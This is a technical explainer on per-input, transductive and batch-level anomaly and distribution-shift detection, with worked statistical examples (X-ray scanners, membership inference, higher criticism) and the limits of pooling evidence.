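# Batch-level and per-input anomaly detection for machine learning models

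## What is the difference between scoring an input and scoring a batch?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding data that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to detect stolen credit cards, network operators to detect break-ins, and hospitals to find scans that show disease or a faulty machine. The same methods can detect when a released machine learning model receives data unlike its training examples, on which it may do much worse. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained an image classifier on one collection of aerial photographs, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on a second collection with matching categories. The model gives no warning when this happens, so a separate detector is needed.

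A detector of this kind starts from a trusted set of data that the operator knows or assumes to be normal. It gives new data an anomaly score, which rises as the data depart from the trusted set. For neural networks, the score often comes from the activations, the internal values that the network computes while processing an input. The operator picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm.

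A raw score means little without the scores of normal data for comparison. The p-value makes this comparison by giving the probability that a normal input would score at least as high. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, estimate it by counting. If 30 of 2,000 trusted images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 30/2,000, or 0.015. An operator who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will falsely flag about 5% of normal inputs.

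Two further measures describe how well a detector finds anomalies. Power is the probability that it raises an alarm on an anomalous case at the chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In both definitions, a "case" can be one input or a whole set of inputs, and this ambiguity causes much confusion.

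### Three arrangements

Call the trusted set T, and let a batch B consist of the inputs x₁ to xₙ.

In per-input scoring, the score of an input xᵢ is a function s(xᵢ, T), where T is reference data fixed beforehand. Other inputs that arrive the same day do not change the score.

Transductive scoring still gives each input its own score, but that score also depends on the other, unlabelled inputs in the batch. In *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write the output as a list, (S¹(B), …, Sⁿ(B)), in which each score is a function of the whole batch B. In their example, a picture of a cat may be normal in a batch of cats and anomalous in a batch of dogs.

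A batch verdict is a single decision D(B, T) about the whole set. It usually comes from a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that two sets of data came from the same distribution. The test raises an alarm when the observed difference between the sets would be improbable under that hypothesis. An alarm signals dataset shift, meaning that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the model's training data.

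### One batch of X-rays, scored three ways

Suppose a hospital receives 100 chest X-rays. Seventy come from the scanner that produced the trusted set and thirty from a new one. To keep the arithmetic small, let a single feature, say contrast, stand for each image. On the old scanner it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new scanner adds 1 to every value. (The numbers are invented, and the trusted mean and spread count as known exactly.)

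Per-input scoring measures how far each image lies from 0. A threshold of 1.96 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the detector flags three or four of the seventy old-scanner images. It also flags about five of the thirty new-scanner images (17%). The radiographer gets about nine alarms, with no indication that a scanner is the cause. The AUROC for detecting new-scanner images is 0.64.

A batch-level test can use the mean of all 100 values, which is 0.3 on average for a batch of this make-up. The mean of 100 normal images has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a mean of 0.3 is three standard deviations from the normal mean, with a p-value of about 0.003. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detects such a batch about 85% of the time, but it doesn't identify which images are anomalous.

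Transductive scoring can raise or lower the AUROC here, depending on how the score uses the batch. Li and colleagues describe a very simple version, which measures each image's distance from the mean of its own batch, in units of the batch's spread. The thirty new images pull that mean towards them, and the AUROC for the new scanner drops from 0.64 to 0.56. One of the detectors that EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried on language models instead fits one bell curve to the trusted data and another to the test batch, then compares how well the two curves fit a given input. On the X-rays this raises the AUROC to 0.76. An image at +1 and an image at −1 are equally far from the trusted mean, so the per-input score cannot separate them. But the batch as a whole leans towards positive values, and comparing the two curves detects this.

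| | Question | Output for 100 images | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input scoring | Is this image unlike the trusted images? | 100 scores | As each image arrives |
| Transductive scoring | Is this image unusual, given the trusted images and the rest of the batch? | 100 scores | When the batch is complete |
| Batch verdict | Does this set differ from the trusted set? | One alarm, or none | When the batch is complete |

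### "Batch-level" means two things

Almansour and Tonguz use "window-level (or batch-level) detection" for a statistical test that gives one decision per set. Li and colleagues also call their method "batch-level", but they mean transductive scoring. A search for the phrase will turn up both literatures, whose researchers can have opposite aims for the same data.

Whether a detector should respond to new imaging equipment depends on the task. Li and colleagues open with the example of a batch of medical images from a new imaging technology. Their detector should still give the normal images low scores, so that diseased or damaged ones stand out. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) aim to detect the change of equipment itself. They altered the mix of scanners in sets of X-rays and mammograms and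 counted how often a test detected the change. A detector that ignored the scanner would fail in this study, although it would succeed in Li and colleagues' study.

A higher anomaly fraction, the share of anomalous inputs in the batch, also makes the batch verdict easier but weakens a per-input score that centres on the batch. If all 100 X-rays in the example came from the new scanner, the batch mean would lie ten standard deviations out, so the batch would be easy to flag. The per-input score would miss the scanner change entirely, because the batch mean would have moved to 1 along with every image. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that normal data make up the majority of each batch.

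Success at scoring individual inputs is no evidence of success at scoring whole batches, or the reverse, even at the same batch size. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) scores each scan against the others in its batch, and in batches of 30 it still reached an AUROC above 0.959 for telling which patients had an abnormality. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used two-sample tests to detect shifts in batches of retinal photographs. With 30 test images, their best method detected a change in the mix of image quality 29% of the time, and with 500 images it did so every time. The studies used different data, but the two figures would not be interchangeable even if the data were better matched, because one measures how well the scores pick out abnormal patients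 and the other measures how often a test detects a shift in the whole batch.

"Online" and "offline" also have different meanings in different papers. In EleutherAI's experiments, on language models trained to answer by a faulty rule in certain contexts, an online detector has access only to trusted data before it scores the test examples. An offline detector also has access to the test set, without labels for which examples are anomalous. Both return one score per example and no verdict on the batch, so "online" there means per-input scoring and "offline" means transductive scoring. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses the words for timing. An offline method needs a complete batch before it can raise an alarm about a shift, while an online method monitors the data stream continuously. This kind of online method may pool everything it has seen so far, which EleutherAI's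 online detectors never do.

### Older terms: point and collective anomalies

The distinction between single inputs and sets resembles an older one between point anomalies and collective anomalies, which Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) draw in their survey *Anomaly Detection*. A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual compared with the rest of the data, such as a card payment far above the customer's usual range. A collective anomaly is a group of related items that is unusual as a group, though each item may be unremarkable. The survey's example is an electrocardiogram in which a low reading, normal by itself, persists for too long.

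Per-input scoring detects point anomalies, while batch scoring detects shifts in distribution, which are neither point anomalies nor collective ones. A shift can resemble a collective anomaly in that no single input is atypical of the original data, as in the subgroup shifts that Koch and colleagues studied in images. But Chandola and colleagues add that collective anomalies can occur only where the items are related to one another, for instance by their order in time, and X-rays of a hundred unconnected patients have no such relation. Shuffling the readings in an electrocardiogram removes the collective anomaly, whereas shuffling the X-rays doesn't change the result of a two-sample test, because the test compares distributions and ignores order. Methods for finding odd sequences are therefore a poor guide to detecting shifts.

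Transductive scoring more closely resembles detecting what the survey calls a contextual anomaly, an item that is abnormal only in its setting, like a $1,000 shopping bill in July from someone who spends that much only at Christmas. In transductive scoring, the batch is the setting. The survey also describes detectors that use no training data and treat the test data as the standard of normality. These detectors assume that normal items are far more common than anomalies, and Chandola and colleagues warn of a high false-alarm rate when they are not. Li and colleagues make the same assumption about their batches.

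In *Failing Loudly*, a study of tests for dataset shift, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note that their problem reduces to anomaly detection when there is only one test example. A verdict on that batch is also a verdict on its only member. A verdict on a larger batch doesn't carry over to each member, and they state that their framework, which aims at "top-level shift dynamics", cannot decide whether any given sample is an outlier. One of their tests trains a classifier to tell test data from reference data, and they can list the images that it most confidently assigns to the test side. This list shows what is typical of the shift but gives no false-alarm rate for the images on it.

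Dadalto and colleagues frame both problems as hypothesis tests. For a single input, the null hypothesis is that the input and the model's prediction for it came from the original distribution. For a window of inputs, it is that the window's distribution is identical to the original. Their window detector still scores each input individually, in both a reference window and the test window. It then computes the cumulative distribution of scores for each window and takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). The same scoring function can therefore be used to judge single inputs or batches, depending on what the method does with the scores.

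### Why two AUROCs may not be comparable

An AUROC over inputs is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC over batches compares shifted and unshifted batches in the same way. In the X-ray example, the per-input AUROC is 0.64. If each batch is scored by the distance of its mean from 0, and every shifted batch of 100 contains 30 new-scanner images, the AUROC over batches is 0.97. This figure also depends on batch size. With batches of 400 in the same proportions, it exceeds 0.999, while the per-input AUROC stays at 0.64 because the individual images are no easier to tell apart.

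*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) reports an AUROC of nearly 1 for its shift test, Detectron, on two similar collections of small photographs. Each case was a set of 100 images, so the result doesn't show that the method could tell which collection a single photograph came from. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a well-placed threshold. In a comparison on other data, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* reports that Detectron raised 1,126 alarms out of a possible 1,700 at a sample size of 100, and all 1,126 were false.

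Almansour and Tonguz also use different measures for single images and for windows of images. For single images they report AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, which measure how well the scores rank images across all thresholds. For windows of 16, 32 or 64 images they report power at a fixed threshold, which is the share of shifted windows that raised an alarm. They conclude that window-level methods generally detected better. That is plausible for noticing that a drone has flown into unfamiliar territory, but the figures cannot establish it because the two measures are not comparable.

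To compare the two methods fairly, both should be used to decide whether a batch has shifted. In the X-ray example, the per-input detector can do this by counting its alarms and reporting a shift when there are ten or more in 100 images. An unshifted batch reaches ten about 3% of the time, and the batch with thirty new-scanner images does so about 36% of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, the test on the batch mean detects the shift 79% of the time. The count misses more shifts because it records only whether each image crossed the threshold, and most of the new scanner's effect consists of changes too small to push an image across it.

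## Why can a batch reveal a shift that single inputs do not?

A batch can reveal a shift that single inputs do not in three ways. First, pooling the inputs can reveal changes that are too small to raise an alarm individually. Second, a statistic of the whole batch can expose a shift that a per-input score misses because the score measures the wrong property. Third, the batch can be abnormal as a set even when every input in it is normal.

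### Weak evidence adds up

Suppose a new scanner adds 0.3 to the contrast of every image, instead of adding 1 to some of them. Contrast on the old scanner still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the contrast itself.

The AUROC for single images is the probability that a random image from the new scanner scores higher than a random image from the old one. The new image's score minus the old image's score has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 2, because the variances of independent quantities add up. The standard deviation of this difference is therefore √2, and the AUROC is Φ(0.3/√2), or about 0.58, where Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. For a shift of d standard deviations, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

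If we score a batch of n images by its mean contrast, the shift in the mean is still d. But the sum of n independent values with variance 1 has variance n, so their mean has variance n/n² = 1/n and standard deviation 1/√n. The shift is therefore d√n standard deviations, and the AUROC for batches is Φ(d√n/√2).

| Images in batch | Shift of the mean, in its own standard deviations | AUROC | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
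|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 400 | 6 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% |

The square root makes small shifts expensive. A shift half as large needs four times as many images for the same AUROC.

Membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a given text was in a language model's training data, is a real example. Models tend to assign only very slightly higher probability to text they trained on. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the membership of a single text as "close to undetectable" and pooling over a dataset as a much easier problem. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini and colleagues combined several weak membership scores for each text, then compared the mean over a suspect set with the mean over texts the model had not trained on. Using 1,000 data points, they separated training from validation data for Pythia-12b,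 with p-values always below 0.1.

That threshold is lenient, and p-values don't show how the AUROC grows with the amount of text. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) measured the AUROC on a smaller Pythia model. For arXiv papers, it was 0.501 for a sentence, 0.528 for a paragraph, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers.

We can check the square-root formula against these results by treating each document in a collection as one independent observation, no more informative than a single paragraph. The last row of the table comes from a model further trained on GitHub text. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

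| Source of text | AUROC, one paragraph | AUROC, 500 documents, by the formula | AUROC, 500 documents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.528 | 0.94 | 0.943 ± 0.025 |
| HackerNews | 0.511 | 0.73 | 0.709 ± 0.340 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.90 | 0.844 ± 0.132 |
| GitHub, after further training | 0.559 | above 0.999 | 0.885 ± 0.064 |

The first three rows fit the formula well, but partly by luck. An appendix to the same paper gives 0.557 for arXiv paragraphs instead of 0.528, which would raise the formula's value above 0.999. The GitHub result falls well short of the formula, as would happen if the documents were similar to one another and therefore not independent. Pooling also cannot help when single inputs carry no evidence of a shift. On GitHub text without the further training, the AUROC was 0.494 for a paragraph and only 0.497 for 500 documents.

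A larger gain than the formula allows is suspicious. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier to separate machine-written from human-written text. Its AUROC rose from 73% for single texts to 97% for pairs of texts from the same kind of source. If the scores follow bell curves, a second independent text should raise 73% to only about 81%. But they also retrained the classifier on pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

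### The limit on any single-input test

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions limits how well any detector can do with one image. A region of possible values, such as "contrast above 0.15", can be more probable under one distribution than under the other, and TV is the largest such difference over all regions. A test raises its alarm when the value falls in some region, so its power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV.

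Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University show that when shifted and unshifted cases are equally common, the best test has an average error of ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance. For a shift of 0.3, TV is 0.12, so the best possible test on one image is wrong 44% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues give the corresponding limit for AUROC, which is ½ + TV − TV²/2. At a TV of 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.6. The limit depends on the feature the detector measures, so a feature that separates the scanners more clearly would raise it, but more computation on the same feature would not.

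A batch also raises the limit on how well any test can detect a shift. For bell curves of equal spread, n independent inputs, each shifted by d, have the same TV as a single input shifted by d√n, according to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science. In the scanner example, TV grows from 0.12 for one image to 0.55 for 25 and 0.87 for 100. With 100 images, the best test's average error is under 7%.

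The best test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the shifted distribution than under the normal one. For independent inputs the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and weak evidence from each input accumulates across the batch whether or not the data follow a bell curve. When the scanner adds d to the contrast, an image with contrast x has a log-likelihood ratio of dx − d²/2. The sum over the batch is n(dx̄ − d²/2), where x̄ is the batch mean. This sum rises with the mean, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other, and no test beats the batch mean for this shift.

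The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies the word "best": no test with the same or fewer false alarms has more power than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof. Let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the normal and shifted probabilities of a batch x. Let T(x) be 1, meaning an alarm, wherever P₁(x) ≥ cP₀(x), and 0 elsewhere. Let T′ be any rival test. For every x,

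(T(x) − T′(x)) × (P₁(x) − cP₀(x)) ≥ 0,

because T is 1 whenever the right-hand factor is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. Summing over all x shows that T's advantage in power is at least c times its excess of false alarms. A rival with no more false alarms than T therefore has no more power.

### How fast the errors fall

When inputs are independent, the best test's error probability falls exponentially as the batch grows. TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* gives the rate using the Chernoff–Stein lemma. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the probability of missing a shift is roughly e^(−nD), where n is the batch size and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of "normal" when the data are normal. For the scanner, D is d²/2, or 0.045.

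The lemma describes very large batches and can mislead for moderate ones. At 100 images, e^(−4.5) is about 1%, but the test in the first table misses 9% of shifted batches. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that such asymptotic results offer no guarantee for finite samples. They derive the number of inputs required, up to constant factors. When the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, this number is proportional to log(1/δ)/h², where δ is the tolerated error and h² is the Hellinger divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

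The number of inputs a detector needs doesn't depend on TV alone. Chakraborty and colleagues state that it is on the order of 1/TV², which is right for the scanner that adds 0.3 but too high for some other shifts. Suppose a faulty scanner leaves a white streak on 1% of its images and a working scanner never does. TV is 0.01, so 1/TV² is 10,000. But a single streak proves the fault, and 230 images from the faulty scanner have a 90% chance of including one. Pensia and colleagues also use an example in which one distribution can produce a value that the other never does, to show that the required number can be far smaller than the asymptotic formula gives.

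### A score can measure the wrong property

Suppose a different fault leaves the mean contrast at 0 but halves the standard deviation, from 1 in trusted images to 0.5 in faulty ones. The detector scores each image by how far its contrast is from 0.

Faulty images tend to lie closer to 0 than normal ones, so the detector usually ranks them as more normal. A faulty image gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one with probability 1 − (2/π) arctan 2, so the AUROC is about 0.30, which is worse than guessing. At the threshold of 1.96, the detector flags 5% of normal images and fewer than 1 in 10,000 faulty ones.

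The variance of a batch reveals the fault. For 50 normal images, it averages 1, with a standard error of √(2/49), or about 0.20. For 50 faulty images, it averages 0.25, which is 3.7 standard errors below the normal average.

Single images contain some evidence of this fault. Reversing the score, so that images near 0 count as anomalous, gives an AUROC of 0.70. No per-input score can do better here, because the likelihood ratio falls steadily with distance from 0. But an operator would have to know about the fault beforehand to choose this score, and it would miss images with extreme contrast. Even with that knowledge, flagging the 5% of values closest to 0 catches only about 10% of faulty images.

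With a batch, the operator doesn't need to guess whether a fault will raise or lower the score. The average distance from 0 is 0.80 for normal images and 0.40 for faulty ones, and with 50 images the gap is nearly five standard errors. So even this badly chosen per-input score detects the fault if the operator averages it over the batch and treats unusually low averages as suspicious too. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison that Dadalto and colleagues apply to windows of scores responds to changes in both directions. Likelihood scores from generative models can also make anomalous inputs look unusually normal, as distance from 0 does here.

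### Every input can be normal when the set is not

Suppose a fault in the hospital's archive picks one normal X-ray at random and sends it 50 times, with slight noise added so that the files are not identical. Anyone who compares the images will see that something is wrong, but a per-input detector can't, because it checks each image separately and each one is normal.

Ignoring the trace of noise, each image in the batch, taken alone, is a random draw from the normal images. A per-input score depends only on that image and the trusted set, so over many such batches it has the same distribution as for normal images. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, whatever the score measures and however good the underlying model is. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags 5% of the copies, but it flags all 50 in one batch in twenty and none in the rest.

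The variance of the batch is almost zero, which reveals the fault immediately. A transductive score could also reveal it, for instance by measuring how close each image is to its nearest neighbour in the batch.

The 2019 survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* gives a run of $75 card payments at the same shop as an example of a collective anomaly.

Group anomaly detection looks for sets of points that are anomalous as a group. *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models* (2018) distinguishes groups of individually anomalous points from groups whose points look regular but have an abnormal distribution. In *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, Muandet and Schölkopf (2014) note that finding anomalous points and then looking for clusters of them cannot detect a group whose members are all normal. Their example from physics is the Higgs boson, which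 appears as a slight excess of certain collision events that may each be unremarkable.

A batch can reveal a shift that single inputs do not, even when the inputs aren't near-copies. Suppose each record in a database has a code that normally takes 400 values equally often, and a fault restricts the codes to a random 200 of those values. To anyone who doesn't know which 200, a single code is still equally likely to be any of the 400. Every per-input score fixed beforehand therefore performs at chance, on average over the possible faults.

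Comparing pairs of records provides evidence that single records lack. A batch of 100 records contains 4,950 pairs. Normally each pair has a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a code, so about 12 pairs match. Under the fault the chance is 1 in 200, so about 25 pairs match, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the normal count. *Communication and Memory Efficient Testing of Discrete Distributions* (2019) describes counting matches as the oldest algorithm for testing distributions. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that this method needs a number of samples proportional to √k/ε², where k is the number of possible values and ε is how far the distribution is from uniform. The test can therefore succeed with far fewer samples than there are possible values.

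### What a batch test needs in order to work

The square-root rule assumes that the inputs are independent. Fifty copies of an X-ray contain no more evidence about a scanner's average contrast than one copy, and correlation between inputs reduces the gain from pooling. The rule also assumes that the shift affects many of the inputs. If an anomaly appears in only a few, averaging dilutes it.

Even when both assumptions hold, the test must use a statistic that the shift changes. Suppose the hospital replaces its old scanner with two new ones, and each image is equally likely to come from either. One scanner adds 1 to the contrast and the other subtracts 1, so the average contrast is still 0. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on the batch mean detects this shift 17% of the time, however large the batch. That is no better than scoring images individually, which also flags 17% of them. A test on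 the batch variance would do better, because the variance has doubled from 1 to 2. With 100 images, that is seven standard errors above normal.

Variance also does not reveal some shifts, such as the one caused by a scanner that adds 0.3 to every image. Statistics computed from pairs of values miss some shifts too. The Gaussian kernel, a common measure of similarity, gives two values x and x′ a similarity of exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The table gives the expected mean, variance and average similarity between pairs for large batches of each kind.

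| Batch | Mean | Variance | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Every image shifted by 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Spread halved | 0 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Near-copies of one image | Value of the copied image | Nearly 0 | Nearly 1 |
| Two scanners, +1 and −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.44 |

Comparing the images in a batch only with each other misses the shift of 0.3, because adding the same amount to every image leaves the differences between them unchanged. Comparing the batch with the trusted set as well makes this shift detectable. Muandet and Schölkopf represent each group by the average of its members' kernel functions, where each function gives one member's similarity to every possible input. For some kernels, including the Gaussian, different distributions always have different averages, so any shift in distribution is detectable in principle. The difference may still be too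 small to detect in a batch of realistic size.

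## When does pooling inputs hide an anomaly?

Averaging a batch weakens the evidence when only a few of its inputs are anomalous. Suppose 99 of the hospital's 100 X-rays are normal and one has a metal artefact that adds 4 to its contrast. Normal contrast again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The artefact moves the batch mean by only 0.04, because it doesn't affect the contrast of the other 99 images.

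If a fraction ε of the n inputs in a batch shifts by d, the batch mean moves by εd. The mean has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so this move is about εd√n standard deviations of the mean.

For the artefact, this is 0.01 × 4 × 10 = 0.4, which gives an AUROC over batches of Φ(0.4/√2), or about 0.61. The AUROC for one artefact image against one normal image is Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, so the smallest fraction they tested is ten times the 1% used here.

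To compare the two methods fairly, both must give a verdict on the whole batch. Suppose the per-input detector flags a batch whenever any image scores above 3. The artefact itself scores above 3 about 84% of the time. A normal image does so with probability 0.00135, so the detector wrongly flags about 13% of clean batches of 100. It flags 86% of the batches that contain an artefact, including those where only a normal image scores above 3. A test on the batch mean with the same false-alarm rate flags 23% of them.

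### How many anomalies the mean needs

A larger batch makes the mean better at detecting anomalies only if it also contains more of them. If there is still one artefact among 400 images, the signal drops to 0.2 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.56. If the fraction stays at 1%, the signal grows with batch size but reaches 3 standard deviations only at about 5,600 images. A batch of that size contains 56 artefacts, and a per-input threshold of 3 would catch about 47 of them while wrongly flagging seven or eight normal images.

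If k of the n inputs in a batch are anomalous, ε is k/n and the signal is kd/√n. This equals d, the shift of a single anomalous input, when k = √n. So a batch must contain about √n anomalies before its mean separates it from normal batches as well as the score separates a single anomalous input from normal ones. That is 10 anomalies in a batch of 100 and 1,000 in a batch of a million.

### Mean, maximum and count

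Besides averaging the scores in a batch, an operator can look at the highest score or count how many scores exceed some moderately high value. The table compares the power of these three tests at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The count includes scores above 2 in the small batches and above 4 in the large one. Because counts are whole numbers, the count test's false-alarm rate can't be exactly 5%. It is 2.7% for the small batches and 4.6% for the large one.

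| Batch | Mean | Maximum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, shift of 0.3 in all | 91% | 13% | 29% |
| 100 inputs, shift of 4 in one | 11% | 77% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 inputs, shift of 2.04 in 1,000 | 65% | 43% | 98% |

Each statistic performs best in one row. The third row is the least obvious case, because the count of inputs scoring above 4 is the best statistic there. In a clean batch of a million, about 32 inputs exceed 4 by chance, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The 1,000 anomalies add about 25 more, or 4.4 standard deviations, while the mean moves by only two of its own standard deviations. The maximum performs worst. The highest of a million normal scores is so high that the alarm threshold has to be 5.3, and on average only 0.5 of the 1,000 anomalies exceed that.

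Replacing the mean with a sum of squared scores still leaves an anomaly diluted. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the sum of squares with the maximum when there may be just one anomaly among n inputs. To detect it, the sum of squares needs a shift of at least the order of n^(1/4), while the maximum needs one of the order of √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. For a million inputs, these are about 32 and 5.

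### Higher criticism

The count test requires choosing a threshold, and the best one depends on how rare and how strong the anomalies are. Higher criticism avoids this choice by trying many thresholds and keeping the most significant result.

The name "higher criticism" comes from the statistician John Tukey. Donoho and Jin (2004) retell his story of a young researcher in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. The researcher runs 250 tests and is delighted to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring the gap between the observed and expected fractions in standard deviations. He suggested that a value of 2 or more would show that the tests as a body were significant, and here the value is about −0.4.

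Donoho and Jin extend this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. For a batch of n inputs, the operator computes a p-value for each, sorts them from smallest to largest, and finds

HC = max over i of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value and i usually runs up to n/2. The fraction of inputs with p-values no larger than p₍ᵢ₎ is i/n, and in a clean batch it should be close to p₍ᵢ₎ itself.

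Searching over thresholds makes a large value more likely to occur by chance. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations in which the critical value for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 4.75 for batches of 1,000 to 125,000. The smallest p-values cause much of this, since a single one that is small by chance can greatly inflate HC. Leaving out p-values below 1/n lowers the critical value to between 3.2 and 3.3. For a 1% false-alarm rate, it lowers the critical value from about 10 to about 4.

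The batch in the third row of the table comes from a simulation in the 2004 paper. Its anomalies raise the number of scores above 3.4 by an average of 4.7 standard deviations, well over the alarm level of 3.3. That threshold alone would trigger the alarm in close to 90% of such batches, and HC also uses all the other thresholds.

### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin study how rare and how weak anomalies can be before no test finds them. In a batch of n scores, they set the fraction of anomalies to n^(−β) and the shift to √(2r log n), so a larger β makes anomalies rarer and a larger r makes them stronger. The batch then contains n^(1−β) anomalies, which is √n when β = ½. This scale for the shift is natural because the highest of n normal scores is about √(2 log n), which equals the shift when r = 1.

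For β between ½ and 1 there is a boundary:

- ρ(β) = β − ½ when β is at most ¾
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is above ¾

If r is below ρ(β), the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to nearly 1 in very large batches, which is no better than guessing. For r above ρ(β), both error rates of the likelihood-ratio test approach zero as the batch grows, but computing that test requires β and r. Higher criticism also achieves this for every r above ρ(β), and it requires neither value.

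The formula follows from a count of scores above √(2q log n), where q sets the threshold. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, a clean batch has n^(1−q) scores above the threshold, with a standard deviation of n^((1−q)/2). The anomalies add n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). Dividing the second by the first gives a signal of n to the power

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

This exponent is largest at q = 4r, where it equals r − (β − ½), so the signal grows with n exactly when r exceeds β − ½. Setting q = 4r puts the score threshold at twice the shift, beyond most of the anomalies. Both kinds of input are rare there, but normal ones become rare faster.

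If r is above ¼, twice the shift lies beyond the highest normal scores, so there's no reason to look further out than q = 1, which gives the second formula. The two formulas agree at β = ¾, where both equal ¼.

The maximum depends only on values near q = 1, so the second formula is its boundary for every β. In this asymptotic sense, the maximum test is as good as any other when β is ¾ or more, but it needs stronger anomalies than higher criticism when β is less. (The caption of the paper's diagram places this difference above ¾, which contradicts the paper's theorem and both formulas.) Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails for all β above ½ when r is at most 1, for the same reason that the mean does.

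These results describe the limit of very large batches, and convergence to it can be very slow. Donoho and Jin calculate that for β = ½ and r = 0.05, the expected signal at the best threshold is 1.6 with a million inputs and only 2.3 with ten billion. Even a clean batch of ten billion typically has an HC of about 2.5.

### Detecting anomalies without identifying them

A batch can contain clear evidence of anomalies even when nobody can tell which inputs are anomalous. For an input with score d, the typical score of an anomaly, the likelihood ratio in favour of "anomalous" is e^(d²/2), which equals n^r. The prior odds that the input is anomalous are about n^(−β). Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about n^(r−β), so the input is more likely to be anomalous than normal only if r exceeds β.

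*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) reports a 2011 theorem by Ji and Jin showing that this line applies to every method. When r is below β, the expected number of labelling errors is about as large as the number of anomalies, which an operator could match by calling every input normal. Above the line, a method can find most of the anomalies. Finding all of them without mistakes requires r to exceed (1 + √(1 − β))².

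The simulated batch from the table and a batch containing 30 anomalies with a shift of 6 fall on opposite sides of the line. Each batch has a million inputs.

| | 1,000 anomalies, shift of 2.04 | 30 anomalies, shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| r | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| Value of r above which some test detects them | 0 | 0.25 |
| Value of r above which the maximum detects them | 0.09 | 0.25 |
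| Value of r above which most can be identified | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value of r above which all can be identified | 2.91 | 2.24 |

In the first batch, an anomaly with a typical score has a probability of under 1% of being anomalous. A threshold of 2.04 would catch half of the anomalies, but it would also flag more than 20,000 normal inputs. The count above 4 still detects that something is wrong 98% of the time. (This batch is on the edge of the range, at β = ½, and it also illustrates the slow convergence. Its r is above the boundary for the maximum, which nevertheless had a power of only 43%.)

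In the second batch, a per-input threshold of 5 catches about 25 of the 30 anomalies and flags 0.3 normal inputs on average. A test on the batch mean would detect this batch 7% of the time.

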